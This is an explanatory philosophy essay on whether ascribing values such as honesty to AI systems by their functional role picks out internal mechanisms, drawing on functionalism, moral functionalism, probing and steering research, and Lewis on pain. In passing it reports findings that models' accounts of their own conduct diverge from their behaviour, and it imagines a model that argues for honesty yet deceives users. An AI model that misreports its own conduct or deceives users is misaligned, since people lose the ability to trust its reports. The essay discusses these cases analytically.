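# Whether attributing values to AI systems by their functional role picks out underlying mechanisms

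## What is claimed when an AI system is said to value something?

People who build, study and use AI systems often describe them as having values and goals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the "values and behavior" that the AI company Anthropic intends for Claude, its language model (a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece). Anthropic also writes that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". A statement that ascribes a value or a goal to a system, such as "this model values honesty", is an attribution. In this usage, a value is a standing tendency to favour some things over others, and a goal is an outcome that a system's actions serve to bring about.

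Two bodies of work bear on whether such attributions pick out anything inside the system. Philosophers have long defined mental and moral terms by role, meaning what a thing does and how it connects with other things, and have argued over what such terms refer to. Researchers who study the insides of language models report finding internal states that predict and alter a model's choices.

Someone who says "this model values honesty" could mean any of three things. The weakest is a pattern claim, that the model answers truthfully across a wide range of prompts, even when a lie would please the user, and would do so in situations nobody has tried. A role claim adds that some state inside the model produces this pattern and plays the same role that valuing honesty plays in an agent, for example by weighing against a misleading answer when the model chooses a reply. An occupant claim also identifies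 that state as particular numbers at a particular layer of the network.

Each of the three has been defended or at least used. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the pattern view of beliefs, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. The contrasting view, representationalism, requires some structure inside the system that reflects what the system believes. For goals, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes behavioural methods, which estimate from observation whether a system pursues a goal, from mechanistic methods, which look for the goal in the system's internal states. The same distinction applies to attributions. The truth of a behavioural attribution depends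 only on what the system does or would do, while a mechanistic attribution also requires an internal state of a certain kind that produces the behaviour. Role claims and occupant claims are both mechanistic.

The pattern claim resembles logical behaviourism, a mid-twentieth-century theory of what mental terms mean. On that theory, "Henry has a toothache" means only that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. Critics replied that a skilled actor may be disposed to do both without being in pain, and that someone determined to hide a toothache may not be disposed to do either. They argued that this is because a mental state produces a particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. The same holds for honesty in a model. Its truthful answers might come from something that favours truth, or from something that favours approval when truthful answers earn it. Defining mental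 states by their role was meant to fix this problem, since a role includes a state's links to other states as well as its effects on behaviour.

### Roles and what fills them

A role is the pattern of causes, effects and links to other states that defines a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple one for pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Functionalism is the doctrine that a state's role makes it the type of mental state it is, whatever the state consists of. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays the pain role in humans and a silicon state plays it in an android, humans and the android can both be in pain. Philosophers call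 this multiple realization, and call the state that fills a role in a given system the role's realizer, or occupant.

Being poisonous works the same way. A substance is poisonous if it has some property that makes it injure or kill a living thing that takes it in. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin in the blood in place of oxygen. The chemistry of each substance is an occupant of the poison role. This chemistry is a first-order property, which a chemist can describe without mentioning poison. Being poisonous is a second-order property, the property of having some first-order property that does the harm.

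The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defined this in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), in a passage quoted in Gozzano's *Second Order Properties* (2003). Given a set B of first-order properties and a condition D, a property F is second-order over B exactly when having F consists in having at least one member of B that meets D, no matter which one. For poison, B contains chemical structures and D is causing injury or death in whatever takes the substance in. For "values honesty", B contains the internal states a model can be in and D is filling the role of valuing honesty.

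It is easy to confuse a second-order property with a property of a property, which David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, calls second-level. His example contrasts having a quaint property, which a person can do, with being a quaint property, which only a property can do. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, shows why this matters, with the case of sleeping pills. One pill contains phenobarbital, another diazepam. The word "dormitive" can apply to the chemical structure, and then it just means that the structure causes sleep. Applied to the pill, it means that the pill has some such structure:

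x is dormitive if and only if there is a property G such that G causes sleep and x has G.

Saying that a model values honesty attributes the value to the model, not to a state inside it. If this is a role claim, it means that the model has some internal state that fills the role of valuing honesty. Philosophers disagree over whether a term defined this way names the second-order property of having a state that fills the role, or the state itself. When several such terms depend on one another, philosophers define them all at once with a device called a Ramsey sentence.

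Attributing values by functional role requires specifying the role. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes this point about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Three research groups had reported "functional" emotions, pleasure and pain, or welfare in language models, meaning states that play the same causal role as these things whether or not the model feels anything. Williams accepts that the experiments found internal states that affect behaviour, but argues that they don't establish what role those states play, since the states could be preferences, judgements of value or part of an act. Researchers also haven't agreed on how detailed the description of the role should be. Some features of human pleasure and pain may be essential to valence and others specific to humans, and the choice of features determines which systems qualify.

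### Three programs with the same ranking

An example far simpler than a language model shows most clearly how much depends on how the role is defined. Suppose three programs choose between four tasks, w, x, y and z, which are offered two at a time, making six pairs. A request can be a question ("Which of these two do you prefer?") or a command ("Do one of these two"). In all six pairs and both formats, each program chooses as if it ranked the tasks w, x, y, z, from most to least preferred.

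Program A stores six verdicts in a table, one for each pair of tasks, and looks up the answer. Program B stores a score for each task, 4 for w, 3 for x, 2 for y and 1 for z, and picks the task with the higher score. Program C stores two separate lists of scores with the same numbers in both, and uses one for questions and the other for commands.

A pattern claim such as "this program values w above the other tasks" is equally true of all three programs. Changing one stored item will distinguish them, but observing more of these choices will not.

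| Program | One edit | Pairs reversed in questions | Pairs reversed in commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Change the verdict on one pair | 1 | 1 |
| B | Set w's score to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Set w's score to 0 in the list for questions | 3 | 0 |

In B, the edit makes w lose every pair it used to win and leaves the order of x, y and z unchanged. A programmer would have to change three verdicts in A to get the same result. If the programmer changes only the verdict on w and z, A picks w over x, x over y, y over z, and z over w, a cycle that no list of scores can produce. A's six independent verdicts allow 2⁶ = 64 different tables, while B's four unequal scores allow only 4! = 24 rankings.

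The size of the edit matters too. If the programmer lowers w's score in B to 2.5 instead of 0, only the pair of w and x reverses, the same effect as editing one verdict in A. So a single reversed pair does not show that a program uses a table. The programs differ in the whole range of effects that edits can have.

Whether the role claim is true depends on how the role of valuing w is defined. Under a loose definition, whatever makes the program choose w over each alternative fills the role. Every program then has something that fills it, although in A this consists of three verdicts that are unrelated except that w appears in each. Under a stricter definition, a single state must bear on every choice involving w, in either format. In B, that state is w's score. A has no such state, and C has two states that each cover only one format. The role claim is therefore true of A and C under the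 loose definition but false under the stricter one, although their behaviour has not changed.

Some language models may work something like Program C. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites a series of studies that found persistent gaps between what models say about their conduct and what they do. It also reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers did. These findings do not prove that separate states produce what a model says and what it does, since one shared state could affect the two unequally. But they make it risky to infer the list for commands from the list for questions. A mix of shared and separate mechanisms is also possible. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists some neurons that unprompted and prompted expressions of a value share, and others that only one of them uses.

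### Two senses of "pick out"

When people ask whether an attribution picks out a mechanism, they may be asking whether it refers to one, or whether we can learn from it which one it is. A speaker can refer to something without knowing what it is. If cyanide is the only poison in a glass, a detective who talks about "the poison in this glass" refers to cyanide, even before anyone has tested the contents. The role she describes and the facts about the glass determine what she refers to, but she needs a laboratory test to learn that it is cyanide.

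Likewise, a user who has seen only the choices of program B can speak of "the state that makes it favour w". If there is exactly one such state, the phrase refers to the score stored for w, even though the user does not know whether the program contains scores, verdicts or something else. If the user says the same of program A, the phrase refers either to nothing, because no single state makes the program favour w, or to a bundle of three verdicts. A statement can also narrow down the mechanism without referring to any particular state. Anyone who learns that one edit reversed all three of w's pairs in both formats can rule out A and C, but still does not know where the score is stored or what number it is.

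Valuing also differs from goodness, because valuing is a state of an agent, while goodness, if there is such a thing, is a property of what the agent values. Program B favours w whatever w is, so if w is forging a signature, its high score does not make forgery good. Moral functionalism defines "good" and "right" by their roles, so it is a theory about the property of things. Its method can also be applied to "values honesty", but its conclusions about goodness cannot. Experiments on models concern valuing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable an object is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it represents some other feature. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. Even the evaluative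 representation is a state of the model, so it does not establish whether the ice cream is good.

### Looking for an occupant in a language model

The edits above were simple because each program keeps its verdicts or scores in labelled places. A language model has no such labels. As the model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across such a list, with some numbers increasing and others decreasing. Researchers often find that movement along one direction correlates with a recognisable feature of the text or the task.

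To find a direction that goes with preference, Gilg and colleagues had two openly available models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and calculated from the choices a score for each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the score from the activations:

estimated score = v · a + k

Here a is the list of activations, v is the direction found by training, k is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With two activations, a = (3, 1), a direction v = (2, −1) and k = 0, the estimate is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The scores used in training are the researchers' summary of the choices. Program A's choices would also yield good scores, although A contains none. The evidence about what is inside the system is therefore the probe's success on the activations, not the existence of the scores.

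A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the model's choices, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In the small example, adding half of v turns (3, 1) into (4, 0.5) and raises the estimate from 5 to 7.5. Gilg and colleagues steered Google's Gemma-3-27B by adding the direction to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. The model's choice moved strongly towards the task where they had added it. Steering is the closest a language model allows to the one-edit test, but nobody knows beforehand how many separate items a change along one direction will affect.

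A further complication, absent from the three programs, is that language models enact personas, characters with their own ways of speaking and choosing. Chatbots present a helpful assistant by default, but users can prompt them to play a different character. When Gilg and colleagues prompted for an evil persona, its preferences among tasks had a weak negative correlation with those of the default assistant (r = −0.146), although the same network produced both. "This model values honesty" may thus be true of the assistant and false of a swindler whom the same model plays on request. Anyone who makes the attribution has to decide whether it is about the network or the character.

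## How does moral functionalism define moral terms?

Moral functionalism is a theory of what moral words such as "right", "good" and "fair" mean. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit modelled it on functionalism about the mind. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that these words get their meaning from their roles in what they call folk morality, a theory that ordinary people already accept, although few could write it out. An act is morally right if it has the property that plays the rightness role in folk morality.

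### Folk morality as a network

Folk morality consists of input, internal-role and output clauses. Input clauses go from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones, for example that killing is typically wrong and that people very often ought to tell the truth. Internal-role clauses connect moral terms with one another. Many people accept one such clause, that an agent ought to take the best option. Others object that this can be too much to expect of a person, but they would probably agree that the best option is always permissible, which is also an internal-role clause. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

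Jackson and Pettit's main argument that these clauses give moral words their meaning is based on how people argue about ethics. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that it permits punishing the innocent (an input clause), that it demands the best act however much the agent must sacrifice (an internal-role clause), and that nobody could live by it (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians answered all these objections, there would be nothing left to argue about, because utilitarianism would have satisfied the clauses that define the moral words.

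One could reply that firm moral opinions are evidence about rightness and do not define it. The meaning of "permissible" seems to stay the same while two people argue over whether killing is ever permissible. Jackson and Pettit ask what else would fix the meaning. An intention to use a word as other people use it is not enough, since the intention can fail and does not settle what those people mean.

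Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, defends a version of moral functionalism in which we discover the role of rightness by empirical investigation, not by reflecting on meaning. Zhong relies on a form of G. E. Moore's open question argument. If "right" meant "such that an ideal observer would approve of it", a speaker who understood both expressions and reasoned without error could not wonder whether an act the observer would approve of was right. But such a speaker can wonder this. Zhong thinks the argument applies to every definition of this sort. The argument is less convincing against Jackson and Pettit, who propose a definition made up of a whole network of clauses, because even a careful speaker might not see at once what follows from it.

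Jackson and Pettit define moral terms by mature folk morality, the theory that people would converge on after enough debate and critical reflection. Current folk morality would make a poor definition because some common moral attitudes should be abandoned and people's moral responses are often inconsistent. For example, their first responses to trolley problems, in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one, often conflict with each other.

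### Replacing the moral terms

The clauses explain "right" partly in terms of "good", and "good" partly in terms of "right", which looks circular. Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed a method for defining theoretical terms that avoids the circle. The first step is to write mature folk morality as one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where M₁ to Mₙ are all the moral terms in it. The second is to replace every moral term with a variable and to claim that some properties fit:

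(∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It is true if there are properties that stand in all the relations that folk morality ascribes to rightness, goodness and the rest. The last step uses the variable that took the place of "right", here xᵢ:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

In words, an act is right if and only if it has a property that fills the "right" place in folk morality while other properties fill the other places. No moral word remains after "if and only if", so the definition is no longer circular.

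A toy theory with only two moral terms, "good" and "right", makes this easier to follow:

- Input: every act that relieves pain is good.
- Internal role: an act is right if and only if it is good and breaks no promise.
- Output: people who believe that an act is right tend to do it.

Replacing "good" with x₁ and "right" with x₂ gives the definition. An act y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that y has x₂, every act that relieves pain has x₁, an act has x₂ if and only if it has x₁ and breaks no promise, and people who believe that an act has x₂ tend to do it.

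Now let x₁ be the property of relieving pain. Then x₂ has to be the property of relieving pain without breaking a promise. If people tend to do what they believe relieves pain without breaking a promise, all the clauses hold and the Ramsey sentence is true.

Other properties could also fit. Suppose x₁ is the property of relieving pain or happening on a Tuesday. The input clause still holds, since every act that relieves pain has this property. But the output clause fails, because people do not tend to do things merely because they believe it is Tuesday. Now suppose x₁ is the property of relieving pain or making someone laugh. The output clause may well hold, since people often do things that they expect to make others laugh. If so, the toy theory has two solutions, and they give different verdicts on a joke that relieves no pain and breaks no promise. The joke lacks x₂ in the first solution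 but has it in the second.

### Which property does "right" name?

Two statements of the theory give different answers about whether the joke is right. Jackson and Pettit (1995) argued in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* that moral evaluations express beliefs, and proposed the role-based account of what those beliefs are about. According to van Roojen (1995), in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, calling an option right on that account means saying it has the "descriptive property" that uniquely satisfies all of folk morality's claims about rightness. In the toy theory, two properties satisfy the clauses, so neither does so uniquely and nothing is right. The 2023 formula requires only that properties satisfying the clauses exist. The joke has x₂ in at least one solution, so it is right under that formula.

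Jackson and Pettit's paraphrase of the 2023 formula still refers to "the property" that fills the place, as if there were only one. They may expect the many clauses of real folk morality to leave a single candidate. The toy theory would rule out the second solution if it had one more input clause, that making people laugh is not enough to make an act good.

The 2023 formula also does not identify what fills the place. Jackson made the same distinction between a role and what fills it in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), which Robinson quotes at length in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*. Jackson thinks reflection alone can establish that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role, but we need experience of the world to learn which property that is. So a moral functionalist can be a utilitarian, a Kantian or neither.

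Zhong distinguishes two kinds of moral functionalism. According to first-order moral functionalism, "rightness" names the property that occupies the role. According to second-order moral functionalism, it names the second-order property of having some property that occupies the role. Zhong classes Jackson and Pettit's 1995 account as first-order. In the first solution of the toy theory, first-order functionalists would identify rightness with relieving pain without breaking a promise, while second-order functionalists would identify it with having some property that fills the "right" place. Lewis and Hilary Putnam disagree in a similar way about mental states.

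Zhong prefers the second-order view, partly because "wrong" seems to name the same property in every possible situation. If the word named an occupant, it would name different properties wherever different things filled the role. The two views also have different consequences for reduction, the claim that moral properties are nothing over and above natural ones. If rightness is the occupant, and the only occupant is a natural property, then rightness is that natural property. This does not follow on the second-order view, because the role could have many occupants. In Zhong's example, one society may be just because it distributes happiness fairly, and another because it distributes opportunities or basic goods fairly, and these societies need not share any natural property that makes them just.

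A defender of reduction can answer that justice is then a long disjunction, the property of having N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on. Zhong replies that such a disjunction is not a real property because it explains too little. Suppose someone says a country has unrest because it is unjust. If we replace "unjust" with "undemocratic or economically unequal or without political rights", we no longer learn what these conditions have in common or why any of them should lead to unrest.

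Jackson and Pettit nevertheless call their formula a reduction, because it states the conditions for being right in wholly nonmoral words. Zhong dismisses this as a logical trick and counts a moral property as reduced only if it is identical with a property that a descriptive science, such as psychology or biology, studies. They disagree here mainly about what "reduction" means. A second-order property can still be reduced in Zhong's sense, since being poisonous is second-order and toxicologists study it. Zhong's case also depends on the claim that nobody can understand the rightness role without understanding other moral properties.

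### Is there exactly one occupant?

Van Roojen doubted from the start that each role has a unique occupant. Whether it does depends partly on which words the method replaces with variables. If "reason", "rational" and "motive" count as evaluative, the method replaces them too, and with fewer fixed words, several sets of properties can more easily fit. If they stay in place, the definition of "right" contains words that may themselves be evaluative, so it is unclear whether the definition reduces rightness to anything natural.

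He also asked what justifies the demand for a unique natural property if folk morality contains no such demand. Van Roojen suggests a possible answer, that whatever fills the roles must be natural if all properties are natural and folk morality is true. But this doesn't show that exactly one property fills each role. Dropping the demand, as the 2023 formula does, removes the need to justify it but brings back the problem of the joke.

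The opposite worry is that no property fits the roles exactly. Someone who insists on a very strong output clause, such as that believing an act to be right always brings a desire that someone do it, might conclude that no property satisfies it and so nothing is right. Moral functionalism is compatible with this conclusion, because it is a theory of what moral terms mean and does not guarantee that they apply to anything. Jackson and Pettit avoid the conclusion by accepting properties that come near enough to filling the roles. They compare this to physicists who, on discovering that atoms can be split, gave up the clause that atoms are indivisible rather than deciding that there were no atoms. Accepting near fits helps when no property fits perfectly, but it does not help to choose between two that fit equally well, and it may add more such candidates.

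### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to theories of this kind is a thought experiment by the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons. They first used it against Richard Boyd, who holds that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. They later applied it to Jackson's theory in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009).

Twin Earth is an imaginary planet almost exactly like Earth, whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English. They use "right" and "good" when they reason about people's well-being. They normally do what they call right, and in most cases they treat such considerations as overriding. In the example, folk morality on Earth mainly concerns the consequences of acts, while on Twin Earth it mainly concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. Elliott and Isserow, who defend Jackson's approach, add a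 dispute in which someone from Earth tells a visitor from Twin Earth that giving to charity is obligatory, and the visitor answers that it is not.

If each planet's folk morality defines its moral words, "obligatory" has different definitions on Earth and Twin Earth, and these can pick out different properties. Giving to charity may have the first property and lack the second. Then a person on Earth who calls it obligatory and a person on Twin Earth who denies this are both correct. They don't contradict each other, much like two people who use "bank" to mean a riverside and a place that keeps money. Yet they do seem to disagree about charity. Horgan and Timmons infer that the word means the same on both planets, which contradicts moral functionalism.

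*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) mentions several critics who recommend accepting the unwelcome result. They argue that the speakers do not disagree, even though our intuitions suggest they do. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend those intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them.

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow agree that the speakers may mean different things, but argue that they can still disagree. In one of their examples, a stranger seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and a woman objects. But in the stranger's language, "conscious" means "able to speak". The two have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree about whether it is acceptable to torture beings that are both conscious and able to speak. Similarly, the speaker from Earth probably believes that there are usually weighty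 reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and the visitor probably does not. This seems a good reply if both mean the same thing by "reason". If each planet's folk morality also defines "reason", a possibility van Roojen raised, the original problem arises again for that word.

Zhong instead looks for a shared meaning by limiting the theory that defines moral words to the most general features of morality, which people on both planets could accept. Horgan and Timmons had already objected that such a general theory would not determine what the words name, because both a consequentialist set of properties and a duty-based set could satisfy it. Zhong answers that this is a problem only for first-order functionalists. If rightness is the property of having some property that fills the role, it can be the same on both planets even if different properties fill the role on each.

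This answer creates a problem in the toy theory. If two sets of properties fill all the places, a lie that does much good might have both the property that fills the "right" place in one set and the property that fills the "wrong" place in the other, which would make it both right and wrong. Zhong could hold that a different set counts on each planet, but would have to explain which one counts when people from both planets discuss the same lie.

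### Disagreement over the clauses

A similar difficulty arises on Earth, where people disagree about the clauses. Jackson and Pettit hope that reflection will bring enough agreement for everyone to share one mature folk morality. If it does not, there may be several consistent theories that mostly overlap, and some apparent moral disputes will only be about words. They accept this possible drawback and argue that every account of moral language faces it, since whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question.

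They compare moral terms to "poisonous". Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous without meaning different things by the word, provided they agree on what it takes for a substance to be poisonous. The comparison does not help with disputes about what it takes for an act to be right, such as whether its consequences are all that matters.

Robinson presses the point against Jackson's earlier book, which allowed that if convergence fails, we should speak of rightness for a particular moral community, a group whose members would end up with the same mature folk morality. Robinson considers what this implies for people arguing now about euthanasia. If each of them already belongs to a definite future community, they disagree only if it is the same one, and they cannot know whether it is. If they don't, their words are vague on the points where the future communities will differ,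 which are likely to be the points they are arguing about. Robinson adds that appealing to critical reflection does not settle the matter, because people can also disagree about what good reflection is.

### Two ways of holding a moral belief

In their 1995 paper, Jackson and Pettit also had to explain why moral belief seems to motivate people. On their analysis, someone could apparently believe that an option has a property that plays the rightness role and still be indifferent to it. According to van Roojen, they answer that people can believe the same moral claim in two ways.

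The intellectual way requires a person to have the concepts used in the analysis and apply them explicitly. A philosopher might work out from the clauses that donating to a hospital has the property that fills the "right" place, yet have no wish to donate. The other way is to be disposed to infer and choose as the analysis would warrant. Someone who has never heard of roles may judge similar cases alike, regard fairer options as more likely to be right, and want and choose the options that come out as right. This person believes that donating is right without having the theory in mind. An ideal believer would do both, but either is enough for belief.

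People who hold a moral belief dispositionally are motivated by it, because wanting and choosing accordingly are part of holding a belief in that way. But the connection between belief and motivation holds only for them, so a philosopher could still accept a moral claim and be indifferent to it. A language model might resemble that philosopher. It could produce a sound argument that honesty is right and still deceive a user whenever this was convenient. A model with the dispositions would be closer to valuing honesty, and dispositional accounts of valuing require only dispositions of some kind.

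### Clauses for "values honesty"

To define "values honesty" by the same method, one needs clauses about a state of an agent. A short set might be:

- Input: the state becomes active when the system believes that a reply it could give is false, whatever the topic.
- Internal role: the active state counts against that reply. If the system also wants to please the user and believes that the false reply would do so, the state and the want pull in opposite directions.
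- Output: the system tends to say what it believes to be true, even when it expects nobody to notice a lie, unless it wants something else more.

The internal-role clause excludes a system that tells the truth only to win approval, because nothing in such a system weighs against telling a lie that would win it.

"Values honesty", "believes" and "wants" are all mental terms, so all three become variables. With C for the clauses and m for the system, the definition is:

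m values honesty if and only if (∃s₁)(∃s₂)(∃s₃) [m has s₁ & C(m, s₁, s₂, s₃)]

In words, the system has a state that fills the honesty role and other states that fill the belief and want roles. C includes m because the clauses have to hold in this particular system.

The questions about uniqueness also arise here. If two states in a model each satisfied every clause, the model would value honesty by this definition, but not by one that required a unique occupant. If a model instead resembled Program C, with one state for answering questions and another for carrying out commands, neither state would satisfy all the clauses, and someone would have to decide whether the pair came close enough to satisfying them.

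As with moral terms, people can disagree about which clauses belong in the definition of an AI system's value. For honesty, some people would add that the system volunteers information the user needs or corrects its own earlier mistakes. Two researchers with different lists could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model values honesty without disagreeing about anything that happens inside it.

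One of Jackson and Pettit's arguments does not carry over to AI values. Nearly everyone accepts that the moral supervenes on the nonmoral, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some nonmoral way. Jackson and Pettit take this to be necessary and knowable by reflection alone, and their formula explains why. If two situations are the same in every nonmoral respect, the same properties fill the roles in both and the same acts have those properties, so the same acts are right. This explanation supports their theory because people already accept supervenience.

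There is no such agreed starting point for mental states. Jackson and Pettit note that the dependence of the mental on the physical is more contentious and at best known from experience. The definition of "values honesty" implies that two models with the same network of internal causes and effects either both value honesty or both don't. But someone who doubts the definition has no reason to accept this implication, so it can't be used to argue for the definition.

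Moral theories and claims about an AI's values also call for different evidence. Jackson and Pettit hold that experiments cannot decide whether utilitarianism is true, because the dispute is about which theory best fits our considered judgements. Such reflection can help settle the clauses for "values honesty", but only experiments can establish whether a given model has states that satisfy them.

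## Does a role description refer to what fills the role?

Suppose researchers experimenting on a language model find a state that satisfies every clause in a definition of "values honesty". People could still disagree about whether "valuing honesty" refers to this state or to the second-order property of having some state that fills the role. Philosophers of mind have argued over the same question since the 1960s, mostly using pain as the example.

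### Two answers for pain

David Armstrong and David Lewis held that "pain" names the occupant of the pain role. Lewis defined a mental state as the state, of whatever sort, that has certain causal connections with what a person senses and does. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, used such definitions to argue for identities between mental and physical states. For pain, the argument runs:

1. Pain is the occupant of the pain role.
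2. A certain pattern of neural activity is the occupant of the pain role.
3. So pain is that pattern of neural activity.

The first premise comes from the meaning of "pain" and the second from neuroscience. The conclusion could have been false, because if another state had filled the role, "pain" would have named that state.

Hilary Putnam gave the other answer, proposing as an empirical hypothesis that pain is a functional state. Course notes from MIT quote him as saying he was discussing what pain is, not what the concept of pain comes to. His model was a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O." A state's place in the table determines which state it is, regardless of the hardware.

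Later functionalists define mental states with Ramsey sentences instead of machine tables because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each state in a table is a state of the whole system. Role functionalists, who follow Putnam, identify pain with the second-order property of having some state that fills the pain role. Realizer functionalists follow Armstrong and Lewis.

The two camps can agree about the pain role, which state fills it in humans, and the result of every experiment. But which camp is right affects whether two differently built systems can share a mental state and whether that state can cause their behavior.

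### The Martian and the madman

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagined two beings who each pose a problem for a different simple theory of pain. The Martian reacts to injury much as people do, but the state that fills the pain role in him is the inflation of cavities in his feet. If pain is a type of human neural activity, he is never in pain. The madman is a human who is sometimes in the same neural state as other people in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want it to stop. If being in pain requires a state that fills the pain role in the individual, he is not in pain. Lewis thought a good theory should allow for both kinds of pain.

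His solution was to make pain relative to a population, as Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain in that population's members. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. So the madman is in pain because his neural state is pain for humans, and the Martian is in pain because his inflated cavities are pain for Martians.

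Lewis's four criteria for the appropriate population are that it should be (1) the human population, (2) a population to which the individual belongs, (3) one in which the individual is not exceptional, and (4) a natural kind, such as a species. Alward counts how many of these criteria each candidate population meets. The numbers in the table refer to the criteria that a population meets for a given individual.

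| Individual | Humans | Its own species or design | Those with the same abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | none exist |
| Madman | 1, 2, 4 | same as humans | 2, 3 |
| Mad Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Ordinary robot | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | none exist |

If the criteria all count equally, they give the results Lewis wanted for the ordinary Martian and the madman, but three populations tie for the mad Martian. Giving less weight to criteria 1 and 3 would break that tie. The robot then poses a problem, because robots of one design are not a natural kind. If criteria 2 and 4 have equal weight, the population of robots of its design beats the human population only if criterion 3 outweighs criterion 1.

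Alward argues that the madman could require the opposite. Suppose humans belong to a larger natural group, and the madman's neural state has the same odd effects in most of its members as it has in him. He is then exceptional among humans but not in the larger group. Both populations meet criteria 2 and 4, but only humans meet criterion 1 and only the larger group meets criterion 3, so humans are the relevant population only if criterion 1 outweighs criterion 3. Alward concludes that Lewis's theory may be beyond saving.

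This assumes that one set of weights has to settle every case, which Lewis denied. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he accepted that the criteria leave some hard cases open. If different choices of kind give conflicting results, what the individual believes or wants is to that extent indeterminate.

The same postscript extends the theory from pain to beliefs and desires, using a pocket calculator as the example. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular ten-digit number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis maintained that a defective unit in this state still has the number in register 17, although the state has different effects in that unit. Similarly, a man might desire fame because he is in the state that is the desire for fame in most people, even if that state plays another role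 in him.

On Lewis's theory, whether an AI system has a value can depend on what counts as its kind. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model, and in one corrupted copy the state that favours honesty in all the others no longer affects any reply. The theory implies that this copy still values honesty if its kind is the whole batch, but doesn't if its kind is that copy alone. Lewis allowed that human brains might differ so much that a person's kind would include nobody else, apart from versions of himself in other possible situations. Separately trained networks might differ that much too, and then each attribution would concern only one network.

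Critics object that describing pain by its causal role leaves out what pain feels like. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied that anyone who talks about this feeling is talking about pain and parts of its role, such as its tendency to make people judge that they are in pain. The objection has less force against a role-based account of valuing, since a person can still value honesty while fast asleep and feeling nothing.

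### "Pain" and "being in pain"

Lewis agreed with Putnam's followers that everyone in pain has something in common. On his definition, a being has this common property if and only if it is in the state that occupies the pain role for its kind. He called the property "being in pain" and kept the word "pain" for the occupant. Human pain and Martian pain are then different states, but a human and a Martian can both be in pain. Lewis thought role functionalists had the right properties in mind but gave them the wrong names, so he did not know whether to call himself a functionalist.

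Lewis's distinction between "pain", which refers to an internal state, and "being in pain", which describes the whole system, applies only partly to "its value" and "valuing". "Valuing honesty" does describe the whole system, but the noun "value" has several uses. When people say that honesty is one of a model's values, they mean what the model values, and "pain" has no such use. When they say that training strengthened the value a model places on honesty, they could mean an internal state or a tendency in its choices. "Its value" works like Lewis's "pain" only if the speaker means the internal state. If a value is a standing tendency to favour some things over others, both expressions describe the system, and referring to the state that fills the role takes a longer phrase, such as "the state that makes it favour honesty".

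So we cannot use ordinary grammar to choose between the two views of valuing. Moral words are even less help, since nobody describes an act as "being in wrongness".

### Naming a state that nobody has found

On the occupant view, a mental term can refer to a state that nobody has identified, much as "the poison in this glass" can refer to cyanide before anyone tests it. The term can also fail to refer, as "Vulcan" did. The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used that name for a planet he proposed to explain a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

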